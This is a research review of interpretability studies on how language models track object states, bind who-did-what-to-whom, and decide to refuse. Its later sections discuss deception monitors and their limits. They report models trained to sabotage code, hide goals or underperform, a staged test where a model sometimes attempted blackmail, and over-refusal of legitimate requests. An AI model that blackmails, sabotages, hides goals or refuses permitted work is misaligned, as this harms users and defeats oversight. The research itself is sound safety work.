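In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned transformers to follow a series of swaps, and the models learned to combine the swaps across their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has less need to do this in the box task, because each operation names its object and the model can go back and find the name later.

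### Putting and removing

The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the opening description. It uses the same four kinds of head, though mostly different heads in the first two groups, and stores the added object's position in the same part of the activations. At the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1", the researchers erased the signal that an object was present. The model then left out the watch but still named the peach. "Put" therefore binds an object to a particular box.

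The binding is imperfect. CodeLlama-13B usually named either the original contents of a box or the object added to it, but rarely both. Putting an object into one box also made the model somewhat more likely to name that object when asked about another box, perhaps because the model tends to name any object in the text.

Removal is harder to study because success means that the model does not give an answer. Tang and colleagues measured the logit for "apple" with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 1" in the prompt. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects, perhaps because it made clear that the answer should be an object. The removed object's logit rose least, so it fell behind the others in the ranking. It also fell behind, though not as far, when the question was about a different box. Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested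 showed the same pattern.

This suggested that the model marks a removed object with a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere. To find the tag, the researchers trained probes to tell whether each object was absent from a given box, present in it, or removed from it. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at the word "jar" and, slightly more accurately, at the box number.

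They then erased the signal at each place in turn. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, and neither did reversing it or strengthening the opposite signal. The model therefore has information about which box the object came from but relies on the tag at the object's name.

The tag's location helps explain why it applies to every box. The model processes "jar" before "Box 2", so nothing stored at "jar" can depend on which box the sentence names later. All the prompts name the object first. A sentence that names the box first, such as "From Box 2, remove the jar", might produce a tag that applies to fewer boxes.

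The signal at the box number also fades as the list of operations gets longer, while the signal at the object stays steady. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models track boxes better when they write out their reasoning, since each step then covers less text.

Moving an object combines removing it and adding it. "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" puts a removal tag on "apple" and a signal at Box 1 that the apple is now there. The tag applies to every box, but the signal applies only to Box 1.

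### Removing the hat from the wrong box

If the tag suppresses an object's name for every box, it should cause mistakes when an instruction names a box that doesn't hold the object. Suppose the hat is in Box 3 and the text says, "Remove the hat from Box 0." Box 0 has no hat, so the instruction changes nothing. But a model that has tagged "hat" as removed would wrongly omit the hat when asked what Box 3 contains.

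Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts of this kind and 300 for each of two other situations. In one, two boxes hold an object with the same name and the text removes it from only one of them. In the other, the text removes an object from one box, then puts it into another. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out and, in those cases, how often erasing the tag at the single layer that worked best restored it.

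| Situation | Left out by 13B | Left out by 70B | Restored in 13B | Restored in 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from a box that does not hold it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold a pill and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

In the first situation, someone who is told to remove the hat from Box 0 but can see that the only hat is in Box 3 might reasonably assume that the speaker got the number wrong. The second situation avoids this problem because the instruction makes sense as it stands. In that situation, even the larger model lost the other pill more than a quarter of the time.

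Some of these omissions could be ordinary mistakes, since CodeLlama-13B often names only part of a box's contents. But in the first two situations, erasing the tag at one token in one layer restored the missing object in most of the failures, which is better evidence that the tag is responsible.

The repair worked less well when the text said the object was put back. To answer correctly, the model must also track that "put" came after "remove", and erasing the tag does not provide that order. The 50% figure for the larger model is unreliable because that model made only a handful of these mistakes. However, its near-perfect score shows that a later "put" can override the tag.

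CodeLlama-13B also made the opposite mistake. On ordinary prompts with one removal, it often named the object it should have left out, so the tag is too weak as well as too broad.

### An action stored without its scope

The removal tag resembles the unscoped tag, one of the four designs, but is slightly less crude because it records what the text removed. It does not record where the object was. Similarly, the match flags that models put on list items do not record which test the item passed.

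The missing part could matter for an agent that manages files. Suppose a user tells the agent to delete the draft from the archive, and the work folder contains another draft. If the agent represented deletion in this way, it might later behave as though both drafts were gone. The box experiments tested only models' statements about the contents, so they do not show whether an agent would delete the wrong file.

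Earlier tests missed the fault because every object in the original task appeared only once. If there is only one jar, removing the jar from Box 2 and removing every jar give the same answer, so a model could have scored 100% without connecting any removal to a box. Tang and colleagues found the tag first and then worked out which prompts would expose it.

A high score on a different tracking test does not rule out the fault either. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked models and people where an object ended up in a short story. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, regardless of how many objects and places were in the story. People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they wrote the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest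 stories to 65% on the hardest ones they saw.

In these stories, objects only move from place to place, and the questions are about an object's place rather than a box's contents. A model could answer many of the questions by finding the last place linked to the object. It would never need to keep one object while removing another with the same name.

The larger model made fewer mistakes in all three of Tang and colleagues' tests, so newer models may rarely lose track of the second pill. But they still struggle with harder kinds of tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier ones, on long sequences of variable assignments and found that none reliably solved problems in which a new value depends on existing ones, as in a swap.

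### Decoding people and objects separately

Removing an object from a box changes only the link between that object and its box. If a model stored each relation separately, that link could be updated without changing the others. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover a record of separate relations from a model's activations.

In Liu's stories, people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and goes to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although the sentence about her walk does not mention it. If she then puts it down and leaves, it stays in the garden. Mary's movement moves the football only while she is holding it.

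One set of decoders tried to read each object's location directly from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of every sentence. Another set read where each person was and who held each object, then combined the two with a fixed rule:

$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_{H_t,\,t} & \text{if someone holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

Here $O_t$ is the object's location after sentence $t$, $H_t$ is the person holding it, and $P_{H_t,\,t}$ is that person's location. An object moves with its holder and otherwise stays where it was.

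With similar decoders, the separate method got 98.1% of object locations right and the direct method 51.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the separate method was trained on different labels and had the rule built in. Separation alone was not enough, since the separate method scored only 46.2% when the decoder had to treat each sentence in isolation. It did well once it could learn which sentences change a person's location or an object's holder, and carry everything else forward.

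This does not show that Qwen keeps such a record. When Liu replaced the model's activations with the input embeddings of the words in each sentence, which contain nothing about the rest of the story, accuracy was 98.5%, slightly higher than before. The decoder could evidently do the tracking itself, given information about what happened in each sentence.

A monitor could still use this result by keeping its own record of who holds what and updating only the relation that each event changes. This would work even if, as Tang and colleagues' probes suggest, the model never forms a complete record.

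### Reaching for an object or for a place

Robots offer a more direct test of whether a model acts on the object named. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copied activations from a robot doing one task into a robot doing another in a different scene. With the model X-VLA, the second robot's path was closer to the first task's path in 99.8% of runs, and the robot never completed its own task. It reached for the places where the first task's objects had been. The activations therefore seem to encode a movement tied to a place, which would not transfer to a new target. The instruction mattered mainly when the scene allowed several tasks, where wrong instructions cut X-VLA's success at the original task from 94% to 10% or less. When the scene indicated the task, the robot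 often completed it even if the instruction named another object. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, likewise found that naming an absent object had comparatively little effect on two other models, while reversing a direction such as "left" had a large effect.

A model can also locate the right object and still reach to the wrong place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the named object with another one in the scene. Five of the six models they tested almost always went to where the named object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in only 42 of 200 attempts, even though its attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place. Excluding successes that a memorised place could explain left 29. Blocking the route from the instruction through the image reduced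 that count to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the movement raised it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes led to the same spot. Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one raised π0.5's rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% on a wider set of tasks.

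## Who does what to whom

The sentences "The model is misleading the user" and "The user is misleading the model" are made of the same words, but only the first describes a model that someone needs to stop. They differ in which entity is the agent, who acts, and which is the patient, who is acted on. These parts in an event are called semantic roles. To tell the sentences apart, a model must bind each entity to its role, much as it must bind each file to an action.

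Word order alone does not identify the agent. In "The user was deceived by the model", the user comes first, but the model is the deceiver. A representation of roles should therefore stay the same when only the grammar changes, and change when the two entities swap roles.

### Comparing whole sentences

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for such a representation in BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all trained only to predict words. They began with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two others:

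- **Same roles, different grammar:** "the author was saved by the lawyer"
- **Swapped roles, same grammar:** "the author saved the lawyer"

They took one vector for each sentence, usually from the full stop at the end, and measured how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction. In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the one with swapped roles than to the one with the same roles. When 117 people rated the similarity of the same kinds of pairs, they rated the sentence with the same roles as more similar to the original.

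A model could represent roles perfectly and still fail this comparison if most of its activations encode grammar and only a few encode roles. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained classifiers to find role information anywhere in the activations. A classifier could take a shortcut with simple sentences, because two that name the same people in opposite orders have the same roles when exactly one contains "by". To prevent this, the researchers wrote sentences about giving in 12 grammatical structures, such as "it was the milk that the man gave the woman". The classifier had to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two.

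Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, did slightly better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar.

Attention gave much better results. A classifier using the attention weights of a single head in BERT got 79% right, and did about equally well however much the grammar differed. In most structures, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient. The classifier used only ten weights per sentence, and these record how strongly words attend to one another, not what the words are, so it had little opportunity to memorise particular givers and receivers.

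So information about roles can exist as a match between two words even if no single vector at the end of the sentence encodes it clearly. But Denning and colleagues did not disable the head to test whether BERT needs it. They also could not run the same analysis on the other three models, in which words cannot attend to later words.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found more role information in activations, though with an easier test. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text, froze their layers, and trained a linear readout to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" about a sentence. The overlap with the correct answers was 36–45%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 45–66%. Untrained models with the same readout reached only 24–26%, so learning to predict words had taught the models something useful for finding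 roles. However, the researchers also let the word embeddings change while training the readout, and the roles in ordinary sentences are often clear from the word meanings alone. For example, a walk cannot take a dog. Denning and colleagues avoided this second problem by using events in which either participant could be the agent.

Zhang and McCoy patched activations in the language model OLMo-2-13B as it completed "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". When the activations came from a prompt about a linguist, the most effective place to patch moved from the subject in early layers to the last token in later ones. The model evidently moves information about the agent to the last token, where it predicts the next word. But "actor" is the only noun that the second sentence has not yet repeated, so the model could complete this prompt without using roles.

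### A workspace made of words

A deception monitor has to turn activations into something a person can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces a way to do this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The part of an activation that a small number of them can reconstruct is its J-space component, which the researchers also call the verbalizable workspace.

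The workspace accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, but some kinds of reasoning depend on it. When the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the workspace although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the workspace changed the answer from 8 to 6.

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how those concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the workspace has further structure that binds them.

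### Four sentences about a doctor

Dawlah and colleagues tested for that structure in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. They wrote groups of four sentences in which an entity was either the agent or the patient, and came either first or second. After each sentence, they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The table shows one group, with the log-odds

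$$\ell = \log\frac{P(\text{doctor})}{P(\text{lawyer})}.$$

| Doctor's role | Sentence | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | 0.994 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| Agent | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 0.995 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
| Patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| Patient | The lawyer treated the doctor. | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

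The model favoured the right person every time, but by a much smaller margin when the lawyer did the treating. One likely reason is that doctors usually treat people and lawyers do not. Averaging the results from the two sentences for each role cancels the effect of word order, and comparing the two averages removes any constant bias towards "doctor".

The full set had 2,400 sentences about three pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. The researchers trained linear probes to read the role of one member of each pair from the activations at the end of the sentence. They did this for the full residual stream, the workspace, everything outside the workspace, and a random subspace with as many dimensions as the workspace. Guessing would give 0.50.

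| Model | Workspace | Random subspace | Everything outside the workspace | Full residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The models therefore had the information, but almost none of it was readable from the workspace. Binding by tensor product would require probes that can multiply activations together, but such probes did no better on the workspace than on the random subspace. The comparison is imperfect because the workspace uses a different set of directions for each sentence, while the random subspace stays the same. But the gap between the workspace and the full residual stream is far too large for this mismatch to matter much.

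The workspace contained some words about grammar, including "Passive" in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Knowing that a sentence is passive helps identify the agent only if the order of the names is also known.

The timing of the question may also have kept roles out of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found that the word "adjective" entered Claude's workspace when they asked for the next word's part of speech before showing the passage. When they asked only for the next word, Claude correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the workspace. Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after the sentence, so the models had not been asked to name roles while reading it. Asking the question first might bring more role information into the workspace.

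### Pushing on roles and removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They added a vector at the entity's name to push the doctor towards the agent role, and reversed the vector's sign to push the doctor towards the patient role. They needed a score that would distinguish a change of role from a general tendency to say "doctor".

Let $G_0$ be the gap between the average log-odds when the doctor is the agent and when the doctor is the patient. In the table, the averages are 8.56 and −1.69, so $G_0$ is 10.25. Let $G_+$ and $G_-$ be the gaps after the two pushes. The binding score is then

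$$B = G_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_+ + G_-).$$

If a push makes "doctor" more likely by the same amount in every sentence, the gap stays at 10.25 and the score is zero. A push that made the doctor an agent would mainly affect the sentences where the doctor is the patient, because the doctor is already the agent in the others. If this push raised the patient average by 5 and the reverse push lowered the agent average by 5, both gaps would shrink to 5.25 and the score would be 5.

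The observed scores were close to zero or slightly negative. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push shifted the log-odds by 1.26 on average, but the binding score was −0.18. An equally strong push along the direction for someone absent from the sentence, such as a chef, gave a score of −0.22. The pushes could change whom the model named in both Gemma models, but they did not affect binding more than the controls did in any of the three models.

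This is weak evidence that the workspace lacks roles, partly because of how the researchers found the direction. They averaged the gradient of the difference between the two names' logits over sentences in which the entity was the agent and sentences in which it was the patient. A push along that direction may just favour "doctor" over "lawyer", whichever role the doctor had. They also tried subtracting the average activation for patients from the average for agents, which is closer to a direction for roles, but at the end of the sentence that direction varied too much between samples to use.

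The editing method also failed a basic check. Swapping "doctor" for "nurse" in the workspace should have made the model more likely to answer "nurse", but the probability rose by less than half a percentage point in every model, and the researchers had required at least five. They acknowledge that the pushes might have failed because the edits were too weak. They edited one token in one layer, while Gurnee and colleagues made some of their successful swaps at every token. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues also found only a weak effect when they tried similar swaps in Qwen3.6-27B. Their results appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses by Dehaene, Naccache and others.

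For future work, Dawlah and colleagues suggest a better check, patching in the activation from a sentence with the opposite roles. If that changed the answer, researchers would know that an edit at that place can affect binding, and how strong the edit has to be.

The researchers then disabled the workspace by removing the ten most active word directions. To separate damage to binding from general damage, they also asked which participant matched a clue about a profession. If $M_b$ and $M_r$ are the model's margins in favour of the correct answer on the binding and recall questions, and $M_b'$ and $M_r'$ are the margins after the removal, the damage specific to binding is

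$$\Delta = \frac{M_b - M_b'}{M_b} - \frac{M_r - M_r'}{M_r}.$$

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the workspace at the entity's name reduced accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, with $\Delta$ = 0.275, compared with 0.006 for removing a random subspace. The damage was similar with two other lenses, including the *R-lens*, a variant designed to give clearer readings in early layers. Qwen3.6-27B showed almost no damage. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but this result is unclear because the model also got worse at recall, and the two tasks were not equally difficult for it before the removal.

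Disabling the workspace clearly damaged binding in only one of the three models. That model still answered 92% of the recall questions correctly, which suggests it had not just lost the information about who was in the sentence. The workspace may help the model connect people to their roles without storing the connection in a form that a probe can read. This model was the only instruction-tuned one of the three, but it was also larger than the other Gemma model, so the experiment cannot show whether instruction tuning or size made the difference.

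### When the probe meets a new pair

The researchers had trained and tested the near-perfect probes on the same pairs of entities. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting a fused code for "doctor as agent". To rule this out, they also trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third.

At the end of the sentence, these probes' accuracy was 0.28 from the full residual stream and 0.32 from the workspace, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to how they set up the probes, because the same reversal occurred wherever they read the activations.

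The labels may be part of the problem. The vector at the end of a sentence covers both participants, so for one pair the label "agent" might mean that the doctor acted and the nurse did not. That doesn't determine whether "agent" should mean the driver or the passenger in a new pair. This would explain accuracy near 0.50, but not accuracy so far below it.

The label is clearer at the entity's own name, because it applies to the word at that position. There, accuracy on new pairs was 0.59 to 0.64 from the full residual stream, but only 0.51 to 0.52 from the workspace. The researchers take this as evidence of a role representation that generalizes across entities and lies outside the workspace.

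Word order partly explains these low scores. In both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", the model has processed only "The doctor" when it reaches the word "doctor". Its activations at that word must therefore be identical, so no probe on them could distinguish the roles. On a group like the one in the table, a probe that was always right when the doctor came second would still score only 0.75 overall.

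But when the doctor comes second, the word "by" reveals the role, and Denning and colleagues designed their second experiment to avoid this shortcut. A probe that detected only a preceding "by" could generalize to new pairs without detecting roles. The random subspace also scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on new pairs, sometimes higher than the full residual stream. A probe that reads thousands of dimensions but learns from only two pairs can easily rely on details of those pairs.

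The evidence for a role representation that works for any entity is therefore only suggestive. The models usually answered questions about roles correctly, so they must represent roles in some form. Denning and colleagues' result for BERT suggests that part of the information may lie in the attention between words, which a probe on a single vector could miss. A stronger test would train probes on dozens of pairs, read the activations after the point in the sentence where the roles become clear, and hold out both entities and grammatical structures.

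### Reading a plan

A monitor that lists the concepts in the workspace would probably respond in much the same way to the two sentences about deception. Dawlah and colleagues did not test those sentences, but the examples in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) show how the problem could arise. The word "fake" appeared in the workspace in three different situations:

- Claude read search results that contained a hidden attempt to manipulate it.
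- Claude read a staged scenario that tempted it to commit blackmail.
- A model trained to sabotage code began to answer an ordinary request.

The deceiver was an outsider in the first case, the researchers running the test in the second, and the model itself in the third. The position of the word "fake" gives a clue to who was deceiving, since it appeared while Claude was reading in the first two cases and at the start of the response in the third. But position can mislead. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared while Claude was reading emails about an executive's affair, and they could reflect a plan to blackmail the executive or just the recognition that somebody could. This version of Claude never attempted blackmail in the original test, although it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the words associated with being tested.

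The word list can still help an investigator decide where to look. Nanda expects the J-lens to help suggest hypotheses, but expects many false positives and does not expect it to flag everything important. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough, partly because a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace.

To tell the two opening sentences apart, a monitor would need to detect who is deceiving whom, as well as which concepts are present. A probe on the full residual stream might do this well for one fixed pair, such as "the model" and "the user", where even a single code that fuses the model with the role of deceiver would be enough. But a real conversation might call them "the assistant" and "Priya", or add an auditor whom the model and the user both try to mislead. A monitor would then need a representation of the deceiver that works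 for new names, and the current evidence for one is weak.

Propositional probes, which pair words by their binding IDs, are a possible starting point for a monitor that detects deception. But either the model or the user could be the deceiver, so the monitor would also have to identify who is deceiving whom.

Another approach is to fix the roles in advance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect false statements and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after a model's answer. The question makes the model the agent and its own answer the action, so the probe does not have to identify who might be deceiving whom. In tests on models trained to have hidden goals and deny them, the probes separated false denials from honest ones well in every model except one trained to underperform at maths. For that model, they ranked a false denial above an honest one only 63% of the time,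 but this rose to 93% when the text included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers argue that, without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal. The method covers answers the model has already given, so it would not by itself identify the deceiver in a plan that involves several people.

A monitor could also describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for doing this, and Dawlah and colleagues propose testing it on roles. A sentence can state who plans to deceive whom, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods may add details that are not in the activations. Researchers could test for that error by using the four-sentence design with the model and the user in place of the doctor and the lawyer. The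 description should name the same deceiver in the active and passive versions, and a different one when the roles change.

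## What a refusal responds to

"How do I kill a process?" is a routine computer question about stopping a running program. "How do I kill a person?" has the same action but a different target, and a chatbot should refuse to answer it. To treat the two questions differently, a model must identify the action and the target, bind them, judge whether the combination is harmful, and decide whether to refuse. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A model that reacts to "kill" and ignores the target may refuse to answer the first question, and a model that correctly judges a request harmful may still answer it.

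A model can't always judge a combination by scoring its parts. Suppose it gives each action a score $a$ and each target a score $t$, and refuses when the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. This could work for the two questions about killing, because "person" could have a higher score than "process". It can't work for requests to arm or disarm a bomb or a neighbour's burglar alarm. Arming the bomb and disarming the alarm are harmful, so the scores must satisfy

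$$a_{\text{arm}} + t_{\text{bomb}} > \theta, \qquad a_{\text{disarm}} + t_{\text{alarm}} > \theta.$$

Disarming the bomb and arming the alarm are harmless, so the scores must also satisfy

$$a_{\text{disarm}} + t_{\text{bomb}} \le \theta, \qquad a_{\text{arm}} + t_{\text{alarm}} \le \theta.$$

Added together, the first two conditions require the four scores to sum to more than $2\theta$, while the last two require the same scores to sum to at most $2\theta$. No set of scores can meet all four conditions, so the model has to use the pairing.

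### Refusals triggered by a word

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which had no safety training, answered "How can I kill a Python process?" in all eight attempts, although adding certain tokens could make it refuse. So a chatbot that declines a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, may still have understood the request.

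Models often refuse a request because of particular words in it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The gap remained when users explained that they were defending a system or had permission.

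Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, made a tighter comparison by adding only one word to the end of each of 20 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Adding words such as slurs and sexual terms raised refusals by 37 percentage points more than adding neutral words did. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model responded to the unrelated word as if it were part of the request.

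The researchers also added irrelevant words to harmful requests that the model often answered. Refusing these requests is not itself a mistake, but here the added word caused the extra refusals. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model, in a separate chat, could pick out the word that didn't belong. Refusals still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position. Across eight models, adding a word at the end raised refusals by 10 to 49 points.

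To see what these words had in common, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt $p$ and pair $w$, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful one, at the end of the input, and split the difference into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for every prompt and word, $A_p$ depends only on the prompt, $B_w$ depends only on the word, and $I_{pw}$ depends on the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, these four terms accounted for 30%, 32%, 15% and 23% of the squared length of the differences, respectively. Different harmful words therefore pushed the model largely the same way. Adding 1.5 times each model's $\mu$ to prompts without the extra word raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, while random directions raised them by at most 2. The combination also affected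 the activations, but $I_{pw}$ could reflect any interaction between a word and a prompt, including ones unrelated to harm.

The common shift appeared late. At the added word, most of the difference was specific to that word and barely predicted whether the model would refuse. Late-layer MLPs produced 73% of the shift at the end of the input.

Training may create these associations. Harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate this wording with refusal too. Harmless requests that models refused were closer to such wording in activation space than those they answered.

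*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on different versions of a dataset. Every version used the same 256 harmful requests, with responses that explained what was wrong, but each added an explicit refusal only when the request contained one chosen word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The resulting models became less willing to answer harmless requests containing the chosen word, while their responses to other requests stayed largely the same. So when the chosen word was "kill", the model learned to refuse partly because of the verb, regardless of its target.

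### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream strongly influenced whether a chat model refused. They calculated this refusal direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Since models usually refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture.

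Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used requests that models got wrong to tell these apart. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because a chat model's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. They then checked which typical requests the mistakes resembled.

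| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to answered requests |

The activations therefore varied with the request's harmfulness at the first place and with the model's response at the second. Zhao and colleagues reported that in Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first place and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way and 0 that they were perpendicular.

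Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test to tell them apart. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", so the model denied that the request could cause harm. The refusal direction seems to make the model more likely to use words of refusal, even when those words mean that a request is safe.

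A reader of the researchers' forum post about the study objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, and that it may work by directly making the model produce words typical of refusals. An apparent decision to decline may therefore be partly a tendency to begin the response with such words.

### Models that do not fit

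Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar separation in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The cosine between its harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16, but it was 0.977 when Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the end of the request, using overlapping sets of examples. A low cosine can therefore reflect where and how researchers measure two directions as well as what the directions represent. The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues sorted are better evidence, because they show harmfulness and refusal differing on the same requests.

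*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers further support from a multilingual model. Harmfulness was easiest to read in the middle layers, and its direction was nearly the same in English and several Indian languages. The change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers. It was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10.

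The causal evidence is less consistent. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with "Certainly" and "No" and found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's judgments. This did not replicate in a second run, which matched the strength of the intervention and compared it with a random direction. The harmfulness direction then reversed none of the judgments and shifted the replies towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore based the causal claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in which the direction reversed 33% of judgments.

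Another experiment asked how much of a model's moral knowledge its refusals use. It relied on pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help handling it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests in a pair, either completely or only along $k$ directions that encode moral content. The share of the effect that these directions carried was

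$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of swapping } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the complete swap}}.$$

The table gives this share for OLMo-3-7B, measured separately for refusal and for the model's judgment of right and wrong.

| Moral directions swapped | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

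Judgment drew on more moral content as the number of directions grew, but refusal levelled off at about the share that a single harmfulness direction could account for. This suggests that OLMo-3 refuses based on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of what else it represents about right and wrong. The evidence is limited because, with 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded test.

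Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, by contrast, seem to draw on broad moral content, since the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Suppressing refusal in that model also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while in OLMo-3 it made almost no difference. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two, but 19 pairs were too few for a firm conclusion.

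Reblitz-Richardson had only correlational evidence linking refusal to harmfulness in GPT-OSS. When Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. In a model like this, the judgment of harm may change while the model is writing, after the activations at the end of the request have been computed.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

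If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model could lose one and keep the other. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original model.

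One explanation would be that the models had forgotten the difference between harmful and harmless requests. To test this, the researchers trained probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured how well a probe separated the two kinds of request with

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{s},$$

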